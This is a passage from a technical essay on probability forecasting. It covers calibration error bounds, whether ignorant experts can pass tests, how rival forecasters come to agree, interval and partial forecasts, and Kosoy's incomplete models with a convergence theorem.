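- If she uses each level 10,000 times, chance moves the number of 1s at each level by about 50 at most, which again adds up to 5,000.

With more levels, the rounding error shrinks but the chance error grows, and 100 levels balance the two. The minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the probability can do as well by using some lottery to choose the forecast.

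Nobody improved on this for more than twenty years, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) did so in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* by making errors cancel. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 0.4, and the next outcome has probability 0.35. If Forecaster says 0.4 again, she can expect to reduce the old error. Dagan and colleagues turn the question of how many errors she can cancel into a game in which one player puts plus and minus signs on a row of cells and removes some of the earlier signs.

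Dagan and colleagues did not calculate how far below 2/3 their exponent was. The lowest explicit exponent is in Dai and Fishelson (2026), *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, which gives an error of order T^0.662942288. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is about 9,500, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues also prove that Reality can force an error of order T^0.54389, or about 1,800. The best achievable exponent is between these two.

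Minimax proofs show that a good lottery exists but don't give a fast way to compute it. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, gives an efficient forecaster whose calibration error bound also has an exponent of $T$ below 2/3.

### Passing without knowing anything

These results help a forecaster who wants to be calibrated, but they also make calibration a worse test of whether an expert knows anything.

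Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, describe the problem with two characters. Bob claims to know how the data arise and announces a theory, which is a probability measure on infinite sequences of outcomes. For each theory, Alice's test specifies which sequences count against it. She wants the test to be fair, so that Bob passes with probability at least, say, 0.95 if he announces the true measure.

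If a test passes the true theory with probability 0.95, Bob can often pass it without knowing anything about that theory. Imagine a game in which Nature picks the true measure, Bob picks a theory, and Bob wants to pass. If Nature moved first, Bob could copy her measure and pass with probability 0.95. By the minimax theorem, he can do almost as well moving first if he may pick his theory at random. The same distribution over theories works against every measure, including those that give all their probability to a single sequence. So Bob passes with probability close to 0.95 on every possible sequence.

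This proof works for any fair test in which Alice, if she accepts a theory, can do so after finitely many outcomes. Further results cover prequential tests that may take forever. In a prequential test, Alice uses only the outcomes and the forecasts that Bob's theory gave along the way, and ignores what it would have forecast if the outcomes had been different. According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant expert can pass if an informed one can, and Eran Shmaya extended this in 2008 to every prequential test.

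In Shafer and Vovk's game, Skeptic bets only at prices that Forecaster has announced, so all of his bets are prequential. Vovk and Shafer say that Sandroni's theorem follows easily from theirs, apart from technicalities. Their theorem does not assume that any probability measure generates the outcomes.

Refutability, which Karl Popper required of theories, does not by itself separate knowledge from ignorance. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a theory about ten days of rain and requires only that it rule out at least one of the 1,024 possible sequences. Bob can pick one sequence at random and rule it out. Whatever the weather does, he has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, even if he knows nothing about the weather.

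Olszewski and Sandroni pose the same question using a contract. Alice offers Bob a reward worth 1 for a theory, with a penalty worth 10 if the test rejects it. If Bob is informed and the test rejects a true theory with probability at most 0.05, he expects at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and accepts. If the test can be manipulated, an ignorant Bob can expect nearly as much whatever happens, so he also accepts and Alice learns nothing from his decision.

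### Tests that ignorance can fail

In 2006, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found a fair test without this loophole. However Bob randomises, there are uncountably many sequences on which he is certain to fail. But their proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, which can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, and it doesn't give Alice a way to work out the verdict. For example, if Bob announces a fair coin and the data are 0 in every third period and 1 otherwise, no researcher can determine whether he has failed.

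Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test without this defect. Alice starts with a fixed list of sequences, such as all those that contain finitely many 1s. If Bob announces a fair coin, she proceeds as follows:

1. For each level k, she checks whether the data agree with the i-th sequence on the list for the first k + i outcomes, for any i.
2. If this happens at every level, and the data are not themselves on the list, she rejects the theory.

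For a fair coin, the probability of such an agreement at level k is at most 1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + …, which is 1/2^k. The probability of agreement at all levels is therefore 0, so a true theory passes with probability 1. For other theories, Alice adjusts the required length of agreement to keep the same bound.

The sequences that lead to rejection repeatedly seem to settle into a pattern and then break it. In one example, each run of zeros is far longer than everything before it. Whatever lottery Bob uses to pick a theory, long enough runs will satisfy Alice's condition for almost every theory he might draw. Bob therefore refuses the contract if he judges it by its worst case.

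But Alice cannot expect to see such a sequence, because for any finite collection of measures, Bob can choose his lottery so that he is very likely to pass under all of them. Olszewski and Sandroni therefore do not claim that an ignorant expert will probably fail, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth.

The test is also not prequential. Bob must deliver a complete theory at the start, which the weather forecaster does not have.

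Prequential tests can work if Alice restricts the theories that Bob may announce. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* describes one for theories in which the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability. The informed expert passes, and a false forecaster cannot manipulate the result. However, Alice has to assume that the order doesn't matter. If it does, an expert who knows the true theory is not allowed to announce it. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) finds a strong connection between restrictions that let Alice discredit strategic experts and those under which Bayesian learning leads to accurate opinions.

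Alice might instead keep her test secret. No lottery passes all prequential tests at once, so Bob needs some information about which test she will use. If he knows the probability that she draws each test, he can still pass with high probability on every sequence. He fails each test she might draw on some sequences, but those sequences differ from test to test.

A more practical solution is to compare two experts, an approach studied by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, and by Feinberg and Colin Stewart. Suppose one of the two experts knows the true probabilities. For each expert, Alice multiplies the probabilities he gave to the outcomes that occurred. The ignorant expert's product divided by the informed expert's product is the capital of a Skeptic betting against the informed one. By Ville's inequality, this ratio has a probability of at most 0.05 of ever reaching 20, however the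 ignorant expert chooses his forecasts. Alice must know that one of the two is informed, because otherwise she only learns which did better.

### What a good record is worth

Vovk and Shafer do not see these theorems as a threat, because they judge probabilities by whether they resist betting. By that standard, forecasts that resist the bets we care about are good, whatever the forecaster knew. They conclude that we can make any sequence of events look random in any respect that we specify beforehand. Perdomo and Recht likewise treat the probabilities as bookkeeping. After the fact, we can pretend that each outcome came from a coin with the announced bias, even if nothing random happened.

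Olszewski and Sandroni agree that the result is positive for a forecaster who only wants her forecasts to have a certain property. But a test open to manipulation helps little if the tester wants to know whether Bob has information, because she is almost certain before seeing any data that he will pass. His forecasts may also be far from the true probabilities, since they need only the properties that the test checks.

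The two sides therefore disagree more about what a forecast is for than about the mathematics. In *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk distinguishes predictions that are decisions, which can be good or bad but never true or false, from predictions that are statements about reality, which we can test and reject. The theorems make a good record weaker evidence for a statement about reality when the forecaster knew the test in advance. A physical theory's success is still impressive if its prices were fixed long before anyone thought of the test.

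*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) points out that even an informed expert can pass calibration tests without sharing what she knows. Suppose she sells umbrellas, and customers buy them whenever her forecast is at least 0.4. The true chance of rain is 0.2 on half of the days and 0.6 on the others. She would sell on only half of the days if she reported the truth, but she can sell every day by always forecasting 0.4, which is perfectly calibrated because it rains on 40% of days overall.

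*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) uses contracts instead of tests. It looks for payments that depend on the outcome and that informed experts accept and charlatans refuse. Such contracts are easier to find when the expert can gather information, because this raises the expert's payoff in the cases where an informed expert would be most reluctant to accept.

### Forecasters who survive must come to agree

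One forecaster's record may show little about what she knows, but two forecasters' records together show more. In 1938 the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys wrote that scientific disagreements tend to disappear as data accumulate. Dawid named a mathematical version of this idea "Jeffreys's law".

Suppose Forecaster I always gives a mismatch probability 0.1 and Forecaster II always gives it 0.3. Skeptic may buy and sell at both prices, and he keeps a separate account, starting at 1, for each Forecaster. Let

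H = √(0.1 × 0.3) + √(0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.967.

Against Forecaster I, he bets so that a mismatch multiplies his capital by √(0.3/0.1)/H ≈ 1.79 and a match by √(0.7/0.9)/H ≈ 0.91. Against Forecaster II, he bets the other way, and the factors are about 0.60 for a mismatch and 1.17 for a match. Either outcome multiplies the product of the two accounts by 1/H², an increase of about 7 per cent. After 137 pairs the product is above 10,000, so at least one account is above 100, whatever the bits were.

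Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, states a general bound. For yes-or-no outcomes with forecasts p and q, Skeptic can ensure that

ln K₁ + ln K₂ ≥ sum of (p − q)²,

where K₁ and K₂ are his two accounts. If neither account ever exceeds 100, the sum is at most 9.21, so the two forecasts can differ by 0.1 or more in at most 921 rounds.

An ignorant forecaster can still pass Skeptic's tests if he has to reveal his bets before she forecasts. His bet against her is zero exactly when her forecast equals her rival's, so a defensive forecaster copies the rival. If she can't see the rival's forecast in time, she has to find another way to get close to it.

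The bound covers only forecasts of the next outcome. Suppose both forecasters give rain a probability of one half every day this year, but one of them expects it to rain every day from next January. Comparing their daily forecasts will not reveal the disagreement before January. Vovk therefore lets each forecaster announce, in every round, a probability measure for the whole future. Skeptic can buy tickets on any finite run of future outcomes and later sell them at the new prices.

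He proves that Skeptic can guarantee one of three results: his capital against Forecaster I grows without limit, his capital against Forecaster II does, or the two forecasts converge. They converge if the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, even one about the infinite future, shrinks to 0. The strategy extends the one above. Whenever the forecasts differ by more than a set amount, Skeptic finds a number m such that they already differ over the next m rounds, buys tickets on those m outcomes from both forecasters, and waits for the outcomes. Each time, the product of his capital against the two forecasters grows by at least a fixed factor, so if this happens infinitely often, his capital against at least one of them is unbounded.

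David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962, but it requires that any event to which one forecaster gives probability 0 also have probability 0 for the other. It says only that a forecaster whose measure meets this condition is certain that the other's opinions will merge with hers. Vovk's version has no such condition and refers to actual betting results. It does have other requirements:

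- Each round has finitely many possible outcomes.
- Both forecasters give complete measures for the future in every round.
- Everybody eventually learns what happened. If nobody ever does, two forecasters can repeat different forecasts forever, and since prices never change, Skeptic never gains anything.

The theorem also doesn't bound the number of rounds that Skeptic has to wait. That number depends on how far ahead the disagreement lies, and Vovk names a version with explicit bounds as an open problem.

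Forecasters who make partial forecasts can survive without agreeing even in the long run, though their price ranges must eventually overlap. If mismatches occur at a rate of 0.05, a Forecaster who sells the ticket at 0.1 and one who sells it at 0.2 can both survive forever. But if one sells it at 0.1 and the other buys it at 0.2, Skeptic can still use his strategy for two exact forecasts of 0.1 and 0.2, because it only ever buys from the first forecaster and sells to the second. After 456 pairs he has at least 100 times his starting capital against one of them.

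## Can a defensive forecaster commit to only part of what it predicts?

K29 gives a probability for the next bit, and for a single bit one probability is a complete forecast. But many outcomes are more complicated than a bit, and Forecaster may want to forecast only some of their features. She may also announce exact probabilities that are reliable only for certain purposes, or a range instead of a single number.

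### Pricing only some quantities

In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk and colleagues describe the outcome of each round by a list of numbers y₁, y₂ and so on, all within fixed limits. Forecaster announces a price fᵢ for a ticket that pays yᵢ. Skeptic buys sᵢ of these tickets, and his capital changes by

s₁(y₁ − f₁) + s₂(y₂ − f₂) + …

In a linear protocol, whoever sets up the game chooses the list of quantities that the forecaster prices. For a die, the list could have one entry per face, equal to 1 if that face comes up and 0 otherwise. The prices would then form a complete probability distribution. A shorter list gives a partial forecast.

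Let y again be the share of the sky that clouds cover at noon, and suppose Forecaster announces only its mean, 0.5. This price fits both a place where clouds always cover half the sky and a place where half of the days are clear and half are overcast. An astronomer who needs a completely clear sky learns only that its lower probability is 0 and its upper probability is 0.5. The upper probability is no higher because Skeptic can start with 0.5, sell one ticket and end with 1 − y, which is never negative and equals 1 when the sky is clear.

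Forecaster can say more by adding a second ticket that pays y². If it costs 0.29, the variance is 0.29 − 0.5² = 0.04, and the upper probability of a clear sky falls to about 0.14. Skeptic can now build the payoff (1 − y/0.58)², which is 1 when the sky is clear and never negative, and it costs

1 − 2 × 0.5/0.58 + 0.29/0.58² ≈ 0.138.

No hedge is cheaper, because both prices fit a sky that is clear with probability 0.138 and otherwise 58 per cent covered.

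The prices on the list must be consistent with one another. If the second ticket cost 0.2, Skeptic could combine the two tickets into the payoff (y − 0.5)² at a price of 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.05, so he would receive 0.05 for taking a payoff that is never negative. Vovk and colleagues therefore allow only price lists that are averages of possible outcomes, or limits of such averages.

Their theorem is the same as for bits. If Skeptic reveals how many tickets he will buy at every possible price list, and these numbers vary continuously with the prices, Forecaster can find a list at which he gains nothing, whatever Reality does. For one quantity, the old proof works. With several quantities there is no simple change of sign, so the proof uses a fixed point:

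1. Start from any allowed price list f and add Skeptic's purchases at those prices. This raises the price of whatever he would buy and lowers the price of whatever he would sell.
2. If the new list is not allowed, replace it with the nearest allowed one.
3. These two steps send each allowed list to another in a continuous way. By the Schauder–Tikhonov theorem, at least one list stays where it is.

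At that list, either Skeptic buys nothing, or the list lies on the edge of the allowed region and his purchases point straight out of it. In the second case, no possible outcome lies further in that direction, so he can't gain from any of them.

K29 and its error bound still apply, with an extra factor equal to the largest possible distance between two outcomes, which is 1 for cloud cover. On days when the forecast is near 0.5, the average cover will be near 0.5 once there are many more than √T such days. This holds in both of the places described above, and we can never tell from the forecasts which one we are in.

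The theorem guarantees that safe prices exist but doesn't show how to compute them. For one quantity, Forecaster can find a safe price by repeatedly halving an interval. Vovk and colleagues left finding a fast, reliable method for several quantities to further research. Perdomo and Recht note that Forecaster's condition, in its most general form, is a "variational inequality", a type of problem studied in optimisation since the 1960s, and they think methods from that field may apply.

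The same idea works for the paired bits. Forecaster treats each pair as one round, takes the first bit as data, and forecasts only whether the two bits differ. The theorem assumes nothing about the data, so her guarantee holds whatever the first bits are.

### Exact probabilities that are reliable for some scores

K29 announces an exact probability p for each bit, which determines the expected value of any bet or decision. Some of these expected values will be wrong in the long run, but a lemma of Perdomo and Recht identifies a class that won't be.

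Call any number that depends on the data, the forecast and the outcome a score, and write it as f(x, p, y). It could be the loss from a decision or the gain from a bet. What matters is how much the score changes when the outcome changes from 0 to 1:

f(x, p, 1) − f(x, p, 0).

Suppose this change is a combination of the features in K29's kernel, with weights v₁, v₂ and so on. Then

|average actual score − average expected score| ≤ C|v|/√T.

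The expected score is the average score we would get if each bit were a coin toss with the announced probability. |v| is the length of the weight vector, and C depends on the forecaster. For K29, C is at most M, the maximum length of the feature vector.

The proof uses the fact that y is 0 or 1. The actual score is therefore f(x, p, 0) plus y times the change in score when y goes from 0 to 1, and the expected score is f(x, p, 0) plus p times the same change. The actual score minus the expected score is (y − p) times the change. If the change is a combination of features, the sum of these differences over all rounds is the same combination of the running totals that K29 keeps small.

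Suppose the kernel is 1 + pp′, whose features are 1 and p. When y goes from 0 to 1, the squared error (y − p)² changes by (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, so the weights are 1 and −2 and |v| is √5. With M = √2, the bound is √10/√T. After 10,000 rounds, the average squared error is therefore within about 0.032 of the average of p(1 − p), the squared error expected under the forecasts.

These two features, 1 and p, don't cover every score. Suppose a market trader can rent a tent for 0.4 a day, and loses 1 if it rains when she has no tent. She rents one whenever the forecast is at least 0.4. Her loss is 1 higher on a rainy day than on a dry one if the forecast is below 0.4, and the same on both otherwise. No combination of 1 and p has this jump at 0.4.

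Suppose Forecaster says 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and it rains on 30, 30 and 90 per cent of those days. The average errors are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. They add up to 0, and so do the errors multiplied by the forecasts:

0.2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.

This record passes the test perfectly. According to the forecasts, the trader should lose (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.333 a day, but she loses (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.367, and more data will not close the gap. On the days with a forecast of 0.5, she would have done better without the tent.

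Forecaster can protect the trader by adding features. K29 requires features that vary continuously with the forecast, so she must replace the step at 0.4 with a steep ramp. Each added feature also weakens the bound. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, a vector of 100 features can have Euclidean length 10, and the guarantee for all the other scores may be up to ten times looser than with a single feature.

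In the cloud example, anyone who looks for the price of a clear sky will see that it is missing. Here the gap is hidden, because a forecast of 0.5 looks the same whichever features Forecaster used. The trader can't tell whether her decision is covered unless Forecaster also publishes the list of features.

### Intervals that no bet can beat

Forecaster can also announce an interval, which lets Skeptic buy at the upper end and sell at the lower end. This makes defence too easy, because she can always announce the interval from 0 to 1, which leaves him no useful bet. Defence is also too easy in the original paired-bits game, where Skeptic can only buy and Forecaster could charge 1 for every mismatch ticket.

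Calibration has the same loophole. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls interval forecasts calibrated if the number of events that happened is between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. If the forecast was a 0.2 to 0.4 chance of rain on each of 100 days, it is calibrated if it rained on 20 to 40 of them. The vacuous forecast of 0 to 1 is always calibrated, since the number of rainy days is always between 0 and 100.

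We therefore need some penalty for wide intervals. For exact forecasts, a strictly proper score, such as squared error, gives a forecaster a reason to be honest. Someone who believes that the probability is 0.3 expects a better score from announcing 0.3 than from announcing anything else. One might hope for a similar score for intervals that discourages both false precision and needless vagueness.

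No such score exists, at least if it has to be a single number. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a theorem of this kind for lower and upper probabilities in 2012. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), Singh, Chau and Muandet prove a version for sets of probabilities. They show that if an honest report must do at least as well as any other report under every probability the forecaster considers possible, then the score must be the same for all reports.

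For a yes-or-no event, we can see why by plotting each report's expected score against the true probability. Each plot is a straight line because the expected score is an average of the scores for the two outcomes.

1. Someone who believes exactly 0.3 must not gain by reporting the interval from 0 to 1. So at 0.3, the line for "0.3" is not below the line for the vacuous report.
2. Someone with no idea must not gain by reporting 0.3, whatever the true probability is. So the line for the vacuous report is nowhere below the line for "0.3".
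3. The two lines therefore meet at 0.3 without crossing, which straight lines can do only if they are identical.

The same argument applies to every other exact number strictly between 0 and 1, and to an interval such as 0.2 to 0.4 if we compare it with an exact number inside it. All these reports earn the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer an honest one.

This result also matters for theories of rational belief. The philosopher Jim Joyce proposed that beliefs are rational because of how close they are to the truth, and that we should represent a belief state by a set of probability functions. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* uses a slightly more general form of the 2012 theorem to argue that these proposals can't both be right.

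### Scoring a forecast by the decisions it leads to

The argument above assumes that the forecaster compares reports under every probability in her interval and has no way to weigh these comparisons against each other. Singh and colleagues let the person who will use the forecast supply the weights. Suppose the user turns each interval into a single number, such as its midpoint, acts on that number and shares the proceeds with the forecaster. This alone gives her no reason to report 0.2 to 0.4 rather than 0.1 to 0.5, since both have the same midpoint and would earn her the same amount.

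The proposed solution is a lottery held after the forecaster reports her interval. The user picks a random point in the interval, say 70 per cent of the way up, and acts on it. The forecaster knows the odds of the lottery but not the result. If every position has some chance of being picked, she has to get both ends right, and she does strictly better by reporting honestly than by reporting anything else.

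This solution assumes that the forecaster also judges her own prospects by whichever weights the user draws. Suppose instead that she believes 0.2 to 0.4 and cares only about the worst case. If the user scores the chosen number q by squared error and the true probability is p, the expected error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

At p = 0.4 this is at least 0.24 for any report. If she announces exactly 0.4, it is 0.16 + 0.2p, which never exceeds 0.24 in her interval, so she does best to hide her uncertainty and announce 0.4. The decision rule also matters in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025), which compares three rules for choosing under a set of probabilities when using proper scores to elicit such sets.

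Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score an interval forecast by the loss that a cautious user incurs by acting on it. The user takes the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss under the forecast. They assume that the true chance of an event may vary from round to round within some set. The forecaster also aims for the best worst-case result.

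Under this score, no constant forecast does better than the true set. But an exact forecast often does just as well, as 0.4 did above. An interval is more useful if the forecaster doesn't know what the user's losses will be. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for any constant forecast that really differs from the true set, the true set does better under some loss function.

They define calibration separately by imagining that the forecaster sells insurance. She takes over the user's loss and charges the largest expected loss that her own forecast allows. The forecast is calibrated if her worst-case average result is zero, which means she neither underestimates the losses nor charges more than the worst case requires.

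For exact probabilities, good scores and calibration go together, but for intervals they can conflict. Suppose the weather follows one of two regimes. In regime A, half the days are calm and half are windy, and it rains on half of the calm days and never on windy ones. In regime B, all days are windy and it rains on 10 per cent of them. The user announces a number and loses its squared error. Each forecast in the table gives rain a probability of 0.5 on calm days, except the vacuous one, which is always the interval from 0 to 1.

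| Forecast for windy days | User's average loss in the worse regime | Insurer's average loss in the worse regime |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The forecast of exactly 0 has the best score, because no forecast can keep the average loss in regime A below 0.125. But it implies that windy days carry no risk, so the insurer covers them for free and loses 0.1 a day in regime B. With the interval 0 to 0.1, the cautious user announces 0.1, which does slightly worse in regime A but lets the insurer break even in the worse regime. The vacuous forecast leads the user to announce 0.5 every day, and the loss is always exactly 0.25, as the forecast implies. The vacuous forecast is therefore perfectly calibrated again, and only its score shows that it is useless.

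### A forecaster who takes bets from strangers

Buying and selling insurance is more than a thought experiment in Zhao and Ermon (2020), in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*. Their forecaster announces a probability μ and a margin c, and then has to accept bets from the people who use the forecast. Someone who chooses a stake b, up to some limit, receives

b(y − μ) − |b|c.

A positive b means buying b tickets at μ + c, and a negative b means selling tickets at μ − c. Zhao and Ermon show that these bets are enough, because any bet that a believer in the interval should accept is at least as good for the forecaster as one of them.

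In one of their examples, Alice is deciding whether to use a medical product. She gains $10 if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't, and the forecast is that it works with probability 0.5. Her expected gain is $4, but the forecast may be wrong for her, so she agrees to pay the forecaster $6 if the product works and to receive $6 if it doesn't. She then gets $4 in either case. If the true probability is only 0.1, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average.

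Any user who stakes the difference between the losses under the two outcomes gets a certain result, which always lies within the range that the forecast implied. This certainty costs the user the forecast's margin times the stake. Alice's stake is 12, so a forecast of 0.5 ± 0.1 would cost her another $1.20 and leave her with $2.80. With a forecast of 0.5 ± 0.5 she would be certain to lose $2, which is the worst that could happen to her without insurance. The insurance would therefore be worthless to her, and this is the only reason a vacuous forecast is safe for the forecaster.

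K29 protects Forecaster against a bet that Skeptic has described in advance. Zhao and Ermon's users choose their stakes after they see the forecast, and some may know more than the forecaster and bet only to exploit her. She therefore adjusts the margin, widening it after she has lost money overall on the bets and narrowing it after she has made money. She aims for an average result of exactly zero, because a profit means that the intervals could have been narrower.

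Zhao and Ermon prove that their algorithm, which chooses its adjustments partly at random, achieves this goal in the long run against any strategy of Nature and the users. Convergence may be slow, because the bound on the average loss shrinks like (ln T/T)^(1/4), which is still about 0.06 after a million rounds, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. If all users insure against the same outcome, the margin can stay at zero, because the forecaster can protect herself by moving μ.

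The theorem does not limit how wide the intervals become. If the outcome always contradicts the forecast, as in the last section, and users bet accordingly, they gain at least 0.5 − c per unit staked. The forecaster then breaks even only if the margin averages at least 0.5, which makes her intervals almost vacuous.

The margins were usually small in the experiments, which did not include such an opponent. Zhao and Ermon ran 20 decision tasks on two standard data sets. The forecaster's average betting loss typically approached zero within a reasonable number of rounds, while several simpler adjustment methods often failed.

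They also simulated an airline using real flight records from 2015 and invented passengers. Each passenger could ask for a payment if the flight was delayed, in return for owing a fee if it was on time. At an upper probability of 0.2, a passenger who asked for $100 would owe $25. Cautious passengers, who otherwise assume the worst, became more willing to fly, which raised both the airline's revenue and the combined benefit to airline and passengers. The size of the gain depends on how many passengers are cautious, which they assumed rather than measured.

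## How do Kosoy's incomplete models forecast from partial hypotheses?

In the last section, whoever set up the game decided which quantities Forecaster would price. Kosoy starts instead with a list of partial hypotheses, some of which may be true, and uses it to construct a forecaster that gives a probability to everything. Its forecasts eventually agree with every true hypothesis on the list.

### Hypotheses as convex sets

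An incomplete model is a convex set of probability measures on infinite sequences of observations. Each measure fully describes how the sequence might arise, and the hypothesis is only that one of them is right. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. To draw a sequence from a mixture of two measures P and Q, we toss a possibly biased coin once, then follow P throughout if it lands heads and Q if it lands tails.

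For the paired bits with a one-sided price, the set contains every measure that gives a mismatch a probability of at most 0.1 after each history h that ends with the first bit of a pair. Write μ(h) for the probability of this history, and μ(h, mismatch) for the probability that it happens and a mismatch follows. The condition is then

μ(h, mismatch) ≤ 0.1 × μ(h) for every such h.

The probability of an event under a mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the members. So if P and Q satisfy the inequality, so does any mixture of them, which makes the set convex. The two-sided version adds the condition μ(h, mismatch) ≥ 0.05 × μ(h) and is convex by the same argument.

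The engineer's hypothesis of a constant but unknown rate between 0.05 and 0.1 is not convex. For example, an equal mixture of the rates 0.05 and 0.1 gives the first pair a mismatch probability of 0.075. After 1,000 pairs with 50 mismatches, it gives the next pair a probability of almost exactly 0.05, so the mixture does not have a constant rate. We can turn the hypothesis into an incomplete model by adding all the mixtures, and Kosoy notes that this does not affect the theorem below.

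Kosoy also uses the stricter paired-bits example, in which the second bit of each pair always copies the first. Marcus Hutter had discussed the idea in a 2009 list of open problems. The paired-bits hypothesis belongs to a family of models that give exact probabilities at some times and leave the observations at other times open. If we only want to predict the next observation, such models resemble the "sleeping experts" of online learning, which predict in some rounds and not in others.

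Incomplete models can also make only a partial prediction about each observation. If the observations are the numbers 0 to 3, a model may predict that the next one is odd without predicting whether it is 1 or 3. Another of Kosoy's models describes a noisy sensor with three possible readings. The sensor gives a random reading 30 per cent of the time, with all three equally likely, and otherwise reports the true state. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.3/3 = 0.1 at every step, whatever the true state is.

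The reverse is also true. If the readings have probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, we can subtract 0.1 from each and divide by 0.7 to get 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which are valid probabilities for the state. The model therefore contains exactly the processes that someone could observe through this sensor, and it assumes nothing about how the state behaves.

### The convergence theorem

After each observation, Kosoy's forecaster announces a probability measure for the whole sequence, which must give probability 1 to what has already happened. The theorem says that for any countable list of incomplete models there is a single forecaster with this property: if the true process belongs to a model M on the list, then with probability 1

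distance from the forecast after n observations to the set of measures that M still allows → 0.

This holds for every true model at once, and the forecaster does not need to know which ones are true. Often several models are true. For instance, if the second bit always copies the first, it is also true that mismatches have probability at most 0.1.

To find what M still allows, we take each measure in M that gave the past a positive probability, condition it on the past, and add any limits of the results. This works if each observation has finitely many possible values, but the general definition is more technical. For the paired bits, we get the measures that give the past probability 1 and keep every later mismatch probability at 0.1 or below.

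The result is disappointing for the engineer's model. No finite record excludes a constant rate of 0.1, so the updated set always contains that rate, even after 1,000 pairs with only 50 mismatches. Forecasts could converge to this set without ever getting close to the observed rate of 0.05.

A longer list solves the problem. For every two rational numbers a < b between 0 and 1, we add the model in which the mismatch probability is always between a and b. There are countably many such models. If the true rate is always 0.05, every interval around 0.05 gives a true model, so the forecast mismatch probability for the next pair must converge to 0.05. The forecaster still knows nothing about the first bits.

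The true process can be any member of M, and an adversary may choose it in response to the forecasts. For example, Reality can contradict the forecast of every first bit, and the forecasts of mismatches will still converge. The forecaster also announces probabilities for the first bits, but the theorem gives no guarantee about them.

Methods that assume nothing about the process being forecast are guaranteed to do about as well as the best hypothesis, but according to Kosoy this guarantee usually covers only short-term forecasts. In Kosoy's approach, the hypothesis has to be true, but it can be very incomplete.

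### Measuring the distance

Kosoy uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also known as the earth mover's distance, to define the distance between two probability measures. It is the largest difference between a payoff's expected values under the two measures, considering only payoffs whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. The slope depends on how we define the distance between sequences. For bits, we can number the positions from 0 and let the distance be 2⁻ᵐ if the sequences first differ at position m. A permitted payoff can then depend strongly on early bits, but only weakly on late ones.

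Without an adjustment, this metric would make the theorem trivial. All forecasts agree on the bits already observed, so after 20 bits any two forecasts are less than a millionth (2⁻²⁰) apart, however bad one of them is. Kosoy therefore rescales the metric after every observation. For bits, we multiply distances between sequences by 2ⁿ after n observations, which is the same as counting positions from the present.

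On this scale, two forecasts that differ by 0.1 in the probability of the next bit and otherwise agree are about 0.067 apart, however long the record is. If they instead differ by 0.1 in the probability of a bit ten places later, they are about 0.0001 apart. The choice of scale determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable, and different choices lead to different forecasters. In the copying example, the forecaster's probability of a copy converges to 1 both for the next pair and for the hundredth pair from now.

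This is weaker than the merging of opinions that Blackwell and Dubins proved for Bayesian forecasters, because merging also covers events that depend on the infinite future. For example, after n perfect copies, a forecaster might give each later pair an independent mismatch probability of 1/n. Her forecasts converge to the copying model, as the theorem requires. But at every stage she gives probability 1 to a mismatch eventually happening, and every measure in the model gives it probability 0.

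A Bayesian forecaster can't merge with every process in the copying model. *Merging and testing opinions* shows that Blackwell and Dubins's condition is essentially necessary for merging, so the forecaster must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process. But the model contains uncountably many processes that each produce a different fixed sequence, and no measure can give positive probability to more than countably many sequences. Kosoy's forecaster only has to get close to the model as a whole.

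### How the proof works

The forecaster plays against many gamblers. After each observation, every gambler chooses a payoff that may depend on the whole future and pays its expected value under her forecast. Before she makes the forecast, he has to reveal how his choice will depend on it.

The first step is to find a gambler who profits whenever the forecast lies outside a model. If a point lies outside a convex set, we can put a flat surface between them. So some payoff has a higher expected value under every measure in the model than under the forecast, and the gambler buys that payoff. For example, if the forecast gives a mismatch a probability of 0.3, the gambler for the paired-bits model sells mismatch tickets at 0.3. He gains at least 0.2 per ticket on average under every measure in the model.

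We can see why convexity matters from a hypothesis that the rate is either always 0.05 or always 0.1. If the forecast for the next pair is 0.075, selling the ticket is profitable at a rate of 0.05 and buying it is profitable at 0.1, so no bet on that pair is profitable in both cases.

The gambler's bet has to change continuously with the forecast, so he has a tolerance, ε. He doesn't bet if the forecast is within ε of the model, and he bets gradually more as the forecast moves further away. Each model needs infinitely many such gamblers, with tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

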